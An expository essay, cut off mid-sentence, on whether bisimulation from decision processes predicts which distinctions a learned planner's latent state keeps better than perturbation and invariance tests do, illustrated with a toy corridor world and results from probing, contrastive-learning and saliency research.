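# Bisimulation as a criterion for which distinctions a planner represents

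## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. Some planners use rules that a person wrote. Others learn to predict from experience, and many of these make their predictions using an internal vector of numbers, called the latent state, instead of the raw image or sensor reading. Nobody decides beforehand that a particular number in the vector will represent, say, the distance to a wall, and ordinary training does not require any single number to represent something a person would name.

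In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. They required its latent state only to support predictions of the reward, the value of a position and the move to play. That state need not match the true state of the game or hold enough detail to redraw the screen. In their words, it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". An interpreter, meaning a person who wants to find out what such a network has learned, therefore starts with a list of numbers and has to work out which differences between situations it preserves. Each preserved difference is a distinction. The forum essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes an ambitious case for this work, arguing that people who could read a system's model of the world could see what the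 system knows and add or remove concepts.

Bisimulation is an equivalence between states that offers a principle for which distinctions to expect a planner to represent. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to states that are also bisimilar. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where such a relation can group observations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper. The more usual approach is to test the network itself by listing changes to the input that ought not to matter, making them, and checking whether the latent state stays fixed. The question is whether bisimulation identifies what a trained planner represents better than that test does.

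### Markov decision processes, policies and values

The standard description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: a set of states; a set of actions; the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s; a reward r(s, a); and a discount factor γ (gamma), at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. "Markov" means that, given the present state, the future does not depend on how the agent got there.

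A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

There is a more useful way to compute it, one step at a time. Taking action a in state s is worth

r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of the next state),

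an expression that Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, calls the one-step backup. If the agent behaves as well as possible from the next state onwards, the best action is the one with the largest backup.

### The corridor world

A very small MDP illustrates most of what follows. A robot is in a corridor, either at the start or at the door. It either has a key or does not, and the corridor wall is either blue or white. The robot never gains or loses a key, and the wall never changes colour. These combinations make eight states. There is also a ninth, the ended state, in which the episode is over and every action gives a reward of 0 for ever.

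The robot has two actions. "Forward" moves it from the start to the door. At the door, "forward" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode if the robot has the key, and otherwise does nothing. "Stay" does nothing anywhere. All other rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9.

| Position | Key | "Forward" | "Stay" | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | Pays 0, moves to the door | Pays 0, no change | 0.9 |
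| Door | Yes | Pays 1, ends the episode | Pays 0, no change | 1 |
| Start | No | Pays 0, moves to the door | Pays 0, no change | 0 |
| Door | No | Pays 0, no change | Pays 0, no change | 0 |
| Ended | – | Pays 0, no change | Pays 0, no change | 0 |

Each of the first four rows stands for two states, one with a blue wall and one with a white wall.

The values follow from the backup. At the door with the key, "forward" gives a reward of 1 and no reward follows, so the value is 1. At the start with the key, "forward" gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value 1, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Waiting one step first would lower it to 0.81.

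A worse policy gives the same states lower values. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between its two actions. At the door with the key, the value v satisfies v = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v, so v is about 0.91. At the start, the same reasoning gives about 0.74, and neither calculation uses the wall colour.

### Encoders, latent states and abstractions

A learned planner receives observations, such as a camera picture of the corridor, rather than the state as a row in a table. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an observation, or a history of observations and actions, into a latent state. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the components that usually accompany it: a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, a predictor that estimates reward from the latent state, and sometimes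 a decoder that turns the latent state back into a picture. MuZero, for example, has no decoder.

The history matters whenever a single observation leaves something out. If the robot carries its key in a closed compartment, a picture taken at the door cannot show whether the key is there, so the latent state has to keep that fact from an earlier picture. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) therefore treats the latent state as a function of the whole history.

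Kim also describes that function as a state abstraction. Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state abstraction as a map from each state of the environment to an abstract state, typically with far fewer abstract states than original ones. Any such map sorts the states into groups, one for each abstract state. An abstraction that leaves out only the wall colour reduces the corridor world from nine states to five. One that leaves out only the key also reduces it to five, but it groups a state worth 1 with a state worth 0.

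An encoder defines an abstraction in the same way, by mapping some states to the same vector. In practice, two vectors of real numbers are rarely identical, so someone interpreting a trained network has to ask how close two latent states are and how the difference between them affects the rest of the network.

### Needed, decodable and used

Three questions about a planner are easy to conflate: which distinctions it needs for its task, which distinctions an interpreter can decode from its latent states, and which distinctions it uses. The answers can differ in every combination, and much confusion about learned models comes from treating evidence about one question as if it settled another.

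Which distinctions a planner needs depends on the task and the output it calls for. To act well in the corridor world, a planner needs no distinctions, because "always go forward" is optimal in all nine states. To predict how much reward is coming, it has to distinguish a robot with a key from one without and, when the robot has a key, the start from the door. To redraw the camera picture, it also needs the wall colour. Kim notes more generally that a latent state can support accurate predictions of future observations and still lose differences that affect reward or the choice of action, while a compact state that is sufficient for control can lack the detail for a realistic picture. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MuZero to make the same point, that a model may reconstruct pixels badly and still be good for making decisions.

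Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set a standard that does not depend on the task. They call a latent model faithful only if predicting forward in the latent space agrees with letting the environment move and then encoding the result, and no two different states share a latent state. A faithful model can serve any task defined on those states, including a future task in which the robot must stop at blue walls. A planner that drops the wall colour fails this standard, even if it predicts every reward in the corridor perfectly. The standard suits someone who wants a reusable simulator, but for someone interpreting a planner trained on one task, it demands more than the task does. Under either standard, one can use the MDP and a statement of the task to work out what a planner needs to represent, without opening the network.

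Decoding does require the network. Researchers usually use a probe, a small model trained to read a named feature from a network's latent states while the network stays frozen. For the corridor, they would collect latent states, label each with the wall colour and train a classifier on some of the labelled states. The colour is decodable if the classifier predicts it well on the held-out states.

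That result depends on the probe. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider pass the true state of a simulated cart and pole through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. A linear probe then reads the state poorly, while a nonlinear probe still recovers it. But a flexible probe may compute much of the answer itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a check for this in which researchers also train the probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and compare its accuracy on the two sets of labels. A probe may also find information that was already easy to read from the raw input. The colour of a wall, for example, is plain in the pixels of a camera picture, so finding it in the latent state would reveal little about what the network had learned to compute.

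A property can also be decodable from a model that does not need it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined this for models of language. As Belinkov describes it, the paper used training data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so a model gained nothing by representing that property. Probes could still decode it.

A planner uses a distinction if the distinction affects its predictions or choices. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a thought experiment in which information is decodable but unused. The latent state has two parts. One contains an accurate model of the world, but the later layers read only the other. A probe with access to the whole latent state will find the world model, even though that model has no effect on the network's outputs. *Understanding AI from the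 Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an ordinary way this can happen, which is that earlier processing leaves behind information that later layers never access. Kim lists treating probe results as evidence about planning among the field's evaluation mistakes.

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the effect. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) does this with IRIS, a network that learns to predict upcoming frames of Atari games. Zhang first trains linear probes to read features such as the ball's position. Each probe defines a direction in the space of latent states, and Zhang then pushes latent states along that direction and measures how much the network's predictions change. Zhang acknowledges that a push along a single direction is a coarse intervention. Its effect is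 also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network's output. An effect on predicted frames also does not show that the feature affects choices. A corridor planner with a decoder might use the wall colour whenever it redraws the wall but never when choosing between "forward" and "stay".

In the corridor world, a latent state could have three numbers, one each for position, key and colour, with a value predictor that reads only the numbers for position and key. An interpreter could then decode the colour perfectly, even though colour is neither used nor needed to compute the predicted values.

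Suppose that during training every robot with a key happened to be in a blue corridor, and every robot without one in a white corridor. The network could learn to compute value from the colour alone. It would then use a distinction that the task does not need, and it would predict a reward for a keyless robot in a blue corridor.

Or suppose the encoder leaves out whether the robot has the key. The planner would then predict the same value at the door whether or not the robot could open it, and the prediction would be wrong in at least one case. But if the robot still always went forward, it would collect every available reward, so an observer who watched only its behaviour would never discover the missing distinction.

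### Two criteria, applied to the wall

The blue and white corridors are bisimilar because, for a given position and key status, every action gives the same reward in both and leads to states that again differ at most in colour. A planner is perturbation-invariant to wall colour if its latent state does not change when someone who has listed wall colour as irrelevant repaints the wall in the planner's input.

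The wall's colour is irrelevant under both criteria. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) would class it as a background distractor, and most people would put it first on a list of irrelevant changes. But bisimulation groups the states of an MDP without reference to any network, so whether a trained planner's latent states follow that grouping still has to be measured. The perturbation test measures a network directly, but only along the changes that somebody thought to list. Few people would think to list the position of a robot that has no key, and a planner could pass every test on the wall without the interpreter learning whether the planner tracks the robot's position.

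## Testing a representation by perturbing its input

A perturbation test begins with a list of changes that should not matter. For the corridor planner, these might include repainting the wall, cropping the edge of the camera picture, changing the background and adding a little noise. The tester applies each change t to each picture x in a set, passes the original and altered versions through the encoder f, and measures the distance between f(x) and f(t(x)).

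That distance needs a scale, because one network may spread its latent states a thousand times more widely than another. A sensible scale is the typical distance between the latent states of unrelated pictures. If two random corridor pictures typically lie 10 units apart, an encoder is close to invariant to paint when repainting the wall moves a latent state by 0.1, but not when it moves it by 6. The tester can instead compare outputs, such as the predicted value or the chosen action. If the latent state for a robot with a key hardly moves under any change on the list, the tester concludes that it represents the concept "robot with a key" and not some accident of the pixels.

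Whoever writes such a list implicitly takes the role of the oracle in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). The paper assumes that this oracle, for instance a human judge, assigns every input its correct label. A change to the input is a nuisance perturbation if the oracle's label stays the same, and a semantic perturbation if the label changes.

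A related test looks for changes that do matter. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes altering part of the input and measuring how much the model's output changes. Repeating this for each region of the screen gives a saliency map, which shows which regions most affect the agent's output.

Perturbation tests have an advantage over bisimulation because they don't need a reward function or a transition model. A tester can photograph the corridors of an ordinary building, for which nobody has written down transition probabilities. The test also takes little compute, since running the encoder on a thousand pictures and ten altered versions of each takes only 11,000 runs. A tester who compares the network's outputs doesn't need access to its internals. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) calls this the major advantage of perturbation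 methods, and lists as a drawback that their results depend on the parameters the tester chooses.

### Training with the same list

Engineers use such lists to build invariance as well as to test for it. In data augmentation, they train a network on altered copies of each picture with its original label. In domain randomization, they vary the colours, textures and lighting of a simulator during training so that a policy cannot rely on any one appearance. A later section compares measured results for domain randomization and an encoder trained by bisimulation.

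Contrastive learning needs no labels at all. The method makes two altered copies of the same picture, called views, and trains the encoder to place them close together while pushing views of different pictures apart. A common loss for this is InfoNCE:

loss = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ]

The vectors q and k⁺ represent two views of the same picture, and each k⁻ represents a different picture. All the vectors have length 1, so a product such as q·k⁺ runs from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for identical ones. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. With τ = 1 and one other picture, an encoder that matches the two views exactly and sends the other picture to the opposite point has a loss of about 0.13, while one that sends every picture to the same point has a loss of log 2, about 0.69.

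Suppose the two views of each corridor picture have randomly chosen wall colours. Colour then doesn't help match the views, so training pushes the encoder to drop it. The robot's position does help, so training pushes the encoder to keep it. This happens even for a robot without a key, which will never earn any reward, because the loss doesn't include reward. A good result on a later perturbation test that uses the same changes mostly confirms that the training worked.

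### The list depends on the task

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the effect of including a change that matters in the list. They trained encoders with MoCo, a contrastive method, on about 125,000 photographs in 100 categories. They then froze the encoders and trained linear classifiers on their outputs to name the object and to identify which of four orientations the picture was in. Adding rotation to the list cut orientation accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, still above the 25% expected from guessing, so training had weakened the distinction between orientations but not removed it. Object accuracy also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

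The proposed method gives the network several output spaces. One is invariant to every change on the list, and each of the others stays sensitive to one kind of change. With rotation handled this way, accuracy on orientation was 65.2%. Whether training with rotation helped still depended on the test. Compared with MoCo trained without rotation, the proposed method with rotation raised accuracy from 29.2% to 34.2% on objects photographed from unusual viewpoints, but lowered it from 48.2% to 42.7% on photographs with blur, noise and similar damage.

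Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, isolated the effect in a toy dataset. Each video shows a handwritten digit moving over a background photograph. One view is a run of past frames, and the other is a single later image, which the experimenters construct so that it shares only chosen factors with the video. After contrastive training they froze the encoder and tested what a linear layer could recover:

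| What the views share | Digit errors | Background errors | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background only | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position only | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

Guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error rate. By that standard, an encoder was almost useless for recognizing digits when its training views shared only the background, and for recognizing backgrounds when they shared only the digit.

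The last row is more troubling for anyone who relies on a list. The views agreed on the digit, its position and the background, so the experimenters had declared none of the three irrelevant, yet the encoder still lost the digit. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries more information, which makes it a shortcut for matching views. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) explains this theoretically, proving that contrastive training has many local minima in which the encoder discards significant information. An encoder can therefore acquire invariances that aren't on the list, and a test built from the list will not find them.

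Later methods still require judgement. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to how networks learn concepts, recommends contrastive learning as a practical way to keep different digits apart, but warns that the augmentations must preserve the concepts' meaning. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a slight rotation, but half a turn makes it a 9. Similarly, repainting the corridor wall is harmless only as long as the reward does not depend on colour.

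### Passing the test by losing distinctions

An encoder that outputs (0, 0) for every picture passes any invariance test. If the test only repaints the wall, a second encoder that outputs only the robot's position also passes, as does a third that outputs position and key. Removing the key reveals the difference, because only the third encoder's latent state changes.

A tester therefore needs a second list, of changes that *should* move the latent state, and has to report the results for both lists. For a planner, the natural source of the second list is the reward, so the test loses some of the advantage of not needing a reward.

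Jacobsen and colleagues found that competent classifiers also fail to react to changes that matter. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, turning its final vector into the one picture that produces it. The first 1,000 numbers of that vector are the scores for the 1,000 possible classes, and only these scores determine the classifier's decision. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a widely used classifier. A search on ResNet-152, a conventional network, also produced pictures that looked like one photograph but had approximately the class scores of another.

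They trace part of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It trains a network to find features that predict the label, but doesn't reward it for using *all* the features that bear on the label. Because their network was invertible, the original picture could still be recovered from its complete vector. The information was decodable but did not affect the decision.

A stricter invariance test can make this worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits. It was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test pictures if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing a finite list of perturbations could not give stronger evidence of invariance.

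They then used an algorithm to alter 100 digits within that limit, pushing each picture towards a nearby digit of another class, and asked people which digit each altered picture showed. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the pictures but agreed with people on 63%. On 50 pictures that one of the researchers altered by hand, the classifier agreed with people on 12%. The guarantee was correct, but the limit allowed changes that turned one digit into another. Networks trained to withstand larger changes did worse on such pictures.

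A measure of the size of a change under which "small" always means "harmless" would fix this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. It would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, so anyone who had it could classify a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

One can also run the test in reverse, without a list of changes to try, by holding the latent state fixed and searching for inputs that produce it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call these inputs model metamers. To make one, they start with random noise and gradually adjust it until its activations at a chosen stage of the network nearly match those of a natural picture. If each stage reads only the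 one before, the activations at every later stage then match too.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, recognition fell as the metamers came from later stages, and it was near chance for the last stage. Many of these images looked like noise to people, though the networks classified them as they did the originals. Results were much the same for contrastive networks, including SimCLR and MoCo, so training with a list of augmentations had not produced invariances that people share. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Among 25 networks trained that way, the degree of robustness did not reliably predict how recognisable the metamers were.

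Two later papers qualify this finding. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports natural-looking ones when the search has to satisfy several networks at once. This fits the earlier study's interpretation that many of these invariances are specific to one network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a different search to find images that other networks classify far better than late-stage metamers, even though these images are further from the original picture. A noise-like metamer therefore shows that a network confuses some noise with a picture, but gives little evidence about what else the network treats as equivalent.

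A planner is too invariant only if it gives the same latent state to two inputs that differ in something the task requires. This is another reason not to judge its metamers by whether people recognize them. A corridor planner that encodes only position and key would predict every reward correctly, even though its metamers would have walls that look absurd to a person.

### When the altered input is unfamiliar

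A perturbation is also hard to interpret when the latent state does change. If every corridor in training was blue or white, a picture of a green corridor may change the latent state because the encoder tracks colour, or because the picture is unlike anything in its training data. Covering the key with a grey patch creates the same ambiguity, because the patch hides the key but also adds a floating grey rectangle. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which explains the actions of game-playing agents, therefore recommends perturbations that remove information without adding any.

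Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain Atari agents. The usual edits to the input, such as blurring or masking, produce screens that the game would not draw, and Atrey et al. warn that the network's function may not be well defined on such inputs. From 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

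"Exploratory Not Explanatory" tests saliency maps by changing the state of the game and letting the game redraw the screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A popular explanation was that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and a saliency map did highlight the tunnel. When the experimenters mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle, the highlighting did not move with the tunnel as that explanation predicts.

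In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. The score does not affect the maze or the enemies, so most people would consider it irrelevant. The experimenters froze it, reset it at intervals, set it to random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, so the agent was evidently sensitive to the display, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. A score that counts down does not occur in ordinary play, so even with the screen redrawn properly, the agent could have lost reward because it had learned to use the score or because the display was unfamiliar.

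Later work tries to stay within familiar inputs by respecting which features occur together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) divides responsibility for an output among features. Each feature's share is the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. An off-manifold method fills in the unknown features independently, which can create combinations that never occur. An on-manifold method draws them from cases that match the known features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) develops the on-manifold approach, and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) adopts it for Atari agents because simple masking may produce unfamiliar states and unreliable explanations.

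The corridor example illustrates this drawback. Suppose again that in training, half the robots have a key and are in a blue corridor, and the other half have no key and are in a white corridor. At the door, the planner predicts 1 if the robot has a key and 0 if it does not, and does not use the colour. When neither the key nor the colour is known, the expected prediction is 0.5.

| Known features | Expected prediction, off-manifold | Expected prediction, on-manifold |
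|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wall is blue | 0.5 | 1 |
| Robot has key | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the two possible orders, the off-manifold attributions are 0.5 for the key and 0 for the colour, which is correct. The on-manifold attributions are 0.25 for each. The on-manifold method avoids impossible pictures, but it wrongly attributes influence to the colour. When two features always occur together in training, this kind of averaging can either avoid unfamiliar inputs or identify which feature the planner uses, but not both. A later section covers swapping parts of latent states between real inputs, which avoids unfamiliar pictures but may produce an unfamiliar latent state.

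*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) analyzes agents in games whose states consist of separate, discrete features. Starting from one state, it finds the connected region of states in which the agent's action stays the same, and the smallest changes that alter the action. This shows both which changes affect the agent's choice and which do not, using states instead of edited pixels. Because the method compares only actions, it would find no distinctions for a robot that always goes forward.

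### What a good list contributes

People who use these methods can fairly reply that the failures above come from bad lists. Tian and colleagues write, "If you know the task, it is often possible to design effective views." They propose that two views should share the information the task needs and as little else as possible. Using augmentations chosen on this principle, they trained an encoder, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on top. This gave 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, the strongest earlier method they list. They could also learn the views when they had partial knowledge of the task from 5,000 labelled pictures. On a smaller image collection, the learned views raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.0% for ordinary RGB pictures, but by only 0.4 points for a colour format that already worked well.

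Tramèr and colleagues also find some support for this reply. Small rotations and shifts don't change a digit's identity, and networks trained with them agreed more often with people about the altered digits. But networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network, even when they were also trained with rotations and shifts.

The reply is convincing when the person writing the list knows the right answers. Most people can tell that a tilted 3 is still a 3, and their judgement is the standard the classifier has to meet. A planner's task consists of rewards and the results of actions, and people's intuitions about which differences matter there are less reliable. In the corridor example, the robot's position makes no difference when it has no key. This follows from the table of rewards and moves, which could also be used to write a list of pairs to merge or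 keep apart.

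## Bisimulation: grouping states by reward and transition

Bisimulation is a general rule for deciding which states of an MDP to merge, and it uses only the rewards and the transition probabilities.

### From automata to decision processes

In the late 1950s, the logicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode studied finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. Two strings are Myhill-Nerode equivalent if, whatever symbols are added to the end of both, the automaton either accepts both or rejects both. For example, if an automaton accepts strings with an even number of 1s, then 11 and 0110 are equivalent, because adding the same symbols to each leaves both with an even number of 1s or both with an odd number. This automaton needs only two states, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. In general, the smallest deterministic automaton has exactly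 one state for each equivalence class.

Programs that run side by side and exchange messages are harder to compare, because the same action can lead to different states. For example, suppose one vending machine takes a coin and then offers both tea and coffee, while another takes the coin and sometimes locks the tea button and sometimes the coffee button. Both machines allow the same sequences of events, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but only the first always lets a customer who has paid choose tea.

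Robin Milner made a start on this problem in 1971 with simulation, in which one program can match every step of another. The unlocked machine simulates the locked one, but not the other way round. decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025) traces the idea's history and cites the computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, who treats simulation as a necessary step towards bisimulation. Under bisimulation, each system must match the other at every step, whichever moves first, and the two vending machines do not.

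David Park supplied that refinement in 1981. Milner's 1980 book had built up an equivalence between processes level by level. Park's version starts instead from a proposed matching of states and checks whether it holds. In Alcatel-Lucent's memorial slides, *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (2011), Milner recalls that Park, who was living in his house and reading the book, came down to breakfast with the idea. According to Sangiorgi's *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (2011), logicians and set theorists reached the same notion at roughly the same time.

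Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to probabilistic systems in 1991. Under their definition, two states are equivalent if and only if they have the same probability of moving to each class of equivalent states (Ferns, 2007, *State-Similarity Metrics for Continuous Markov Decision Processes*). *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) applied this to MDPs, and Givan, Dean and Greig published a fuller treatment in 2003. They wanted to shrink planning problems that were too large to solve, not to interpret neural networks.

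### The definition

An equivalence relation sorts the states of an MDP into classes. It is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy two conditions for every action a:

r(s, a) = r(t, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every class C

P(C | s, a) is the total probability of arriving anywhere in class C. Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation puts them in the same class.

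Bisimulation compares the total probability of reaching each class because the probabilities of reaching individual states often differ. "Forward" from the start of a blue corridor leads to a blue door with probability 1. From the start of a white corridor, it leads to a white door instead, so the probability of reaching the blue door is 0. If the two doors share a class, both starting states reach that class with probability 1. In *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Castro (2019) takes a grid that an agent has to cross, adds an exact copy of it, and gives the agent a 50% chance of jumping to the other copy at each move. This doubles the number of states without changing the planning problem, and bisimulation merges each cell with its copy.

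In practice, one checks for bisimilarity by proposing a way to group the states and then testing it, although the definition sounds circular because it calls two states bisimilar if they lead to bisimilar states. For the corridor world, nine classes of one state each pass the test trivially. Five classes that ignore only the wall colour also pass. Two classes, one for the door-with-key states and one for everything else, fail because "forward" leads to the door-with-key class from the start with a key but not from the start without one.

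Several sortings can therefore pass, but one of them is always the coarsest. Any two that pass can be combined by putting states s and t in the same class whenever a chain of states connects them and each neighbouring pair in the chain shares a class in at least one of the two sortings. Neighbouring states in the chain have equal rewards. They also have the same probability of moving into each combined class, because that class is a union of whole classes from either original sorting. The combined sorting therefore passes. A finite MDP has only finitely many sortings, so combining all those that pass gives a single coarsest bisimulation, which merges every pair of bisimilar states.

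Bisimilar states also have equal optimal values. Suppose the agent has n steps left. With no steps left, every state is worth 0. If bisimilar states are worth the same with n steps left, then each class C has a single value vₙ(C), and with one more step left, action a in state s is worth

r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(C | s, a) vₙ(C),

where the sum runs over the classes. Every quantity in this expression is the same for a state t bisimilar to s, so the values stay equal however many steps one adds, and they remain equal in the limit.

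The argument also proves that each *action* has the same value in both states, so the same actions are optimal in both. A planner can therefore solve a smaller MDP with one state per class and apply the solution for each class to all the original states in it. Dean and Givan prove that this reduced MDP gives an exact solution to the original.

Bisimilar states can have different values under a policy that treats them differently. For example, a robot that has the key, and goes forward in blue corridors but stays put in white ones, collects a reward of 1 at a blue door and nothing at a white one.

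### Splitting the corridor world

Partition refinement finds the coarsest bisimulation by starting with large groups of states and splitting them only when necessary. Dean and Givan call a group, or block, stable if, for each action, all its states have the same probability of moving into any given block. Their algorithm first groups the states by reward, then repeatedly splits an unstable block into the largest stable pieces until every block is stable.

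| Step | What separates the states | Sizes of the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Before any split | – | 9 |
| Split by reward | "Forward" pays 1 only at the door with the key | 2 and 7 |
| Split by transition | "Forward" leads to the door with the key only from the start with the key | 2, 2 and 5 |
| Check again | Nothing | 2, 2 and 5 |

Splitting by reward separates the blue and white versions of the door with the key from the other seven states. Among those seven, "forward" takes only the two start-with-key states into the door-with-key block, so the seven split into two and five. The five are the ended state and, in both colours, the start without a key and the door without a key. None of these five ever gives a reward, and no action leads out of the group. Every block is now stable, so the nine states reduce to three blocks.

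The description no longer includes wall colour, and it includes position only for robots with a key. The ended state, where the robot has opened the door and collected its reward, is now in the same class as states where the robot never had a key, because neither has any reward to come.

The algorithm never needs to undo a split. At every stage, each block is a union of final classes. Two bisimilar states have the same probability of reaching each final class, so they also have the same probability of reaching each block. If two states in a block differ in their probability of reaching some block, they cannot be bisimilar, and separating them is correct regardless of the order of splits.

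### A formula for every difference

Partition refinement separates states without giving a description of the difference. Matthew Hennessy and Milner provided one with a small logical language for systems like the vending machines. Its formulas start from "true" and combine through "not", "and" and ⟨a⟩φ, which means that some a-step leads to a state where φ holds. The formula

⟨coin⟩(⟨tea⟩true and ⟨coffee⟩true)

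means that one can insert a coin and reach a state in which both drinks are available. It is true of the unlocked machine and false of the locked one.

By the Hennessy-Milner theorem, two states in an image-finite system satisfy exactly the same formulas if and only if they are bisimilar. A system is image-finite if each action leads from each state to only finitely many possible next states. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) states this condition and gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem.

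The proof constructs the formula directly. Suppose s can take an a-step to s′, and t has no a-step to a state equivalent to s′. For each state t can reach by an a-step, take a formula that is true at s′ and false at that state. Join these formulas with "and" to make φ, so that ⟨a⟩φ is true at s and false at t. The condition is needed because if t had infinitely many such next states, φ could be infinitely long, and the language has no infinitely long formulas.

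The theorem fails without the condition. Let s have branches of every finite length, and let t have the same branches plus one that never ends. The two are not bisimilar, because t can move onto the endless branch and s has no matching move. But any one formula describes only a fixed number of steps, so it can't distinguish the endless branch from a long enough finite one, and s and t satisfy the same formulas.

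MDPs need a logic with probabilities. In *Disjunctive Probabilistic Modal Logic is Enough for Bisimilarity on Reactive Probabilistic Systems* (2016), the formula ⟨a⟩ₚφ means that action a leads, with probability at least p, to a state where φ holds. Formulas built from "true", "or" and this operator are enough to distinguish any two states that are not bisimilar. "Reactive" means that an action in a given state has a single probability distribution over next states, as in an MDP. When an action can lead to any of several distributions, *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2011) gives a richer language and a corresponding theorem for systems with finite branching.

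To cover rewards, we can add basic statements such as "'forward' gives a reward of 1". *Library-Grade Modal Logic* also requires bisimilar states to agree on basic statements. Statements about reward meet this condition because bisimilar states have equal rewards by definition. "The wall is blue" violates it, and adding it to the language would separate bisimilar states.

Two formulas describe all the differences in the corridor world. The first, "'forward' pays 1", is true only at the door with the key. The second, "⟨forward⟩₁ ('forward' pays 1)", is true only at the start with the key. It means that going forward is certain to lead to a state where going forward again pays 1. The number of steps in each formula corresponds to the round in which partition refinement separated the states. The formulas describe what the actions lead to without mentioning a key, so an interpreter who wants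 to use the word "key" has to make that connection separately.

### A distance between states

A small change in transition probabilities can break exact equivalence. Suppose the floor is slightly slippery near the start of the white corridor, so that "forward" reaches the door with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. For a robot with a key, the white start is now worth about 0.899 instead of 0.9. This difference in value hardly matters, but the blue and white starts are no longer bisimilar, so the three classes become four. The formula above for the start with the key requires certainty, so it is true in the blue corridor but false in the white one.

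In practice, people usually estimate transition probabilities from data, and as Castro notes, two estimates are very unlikely to match exactly. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In its simplest form it is

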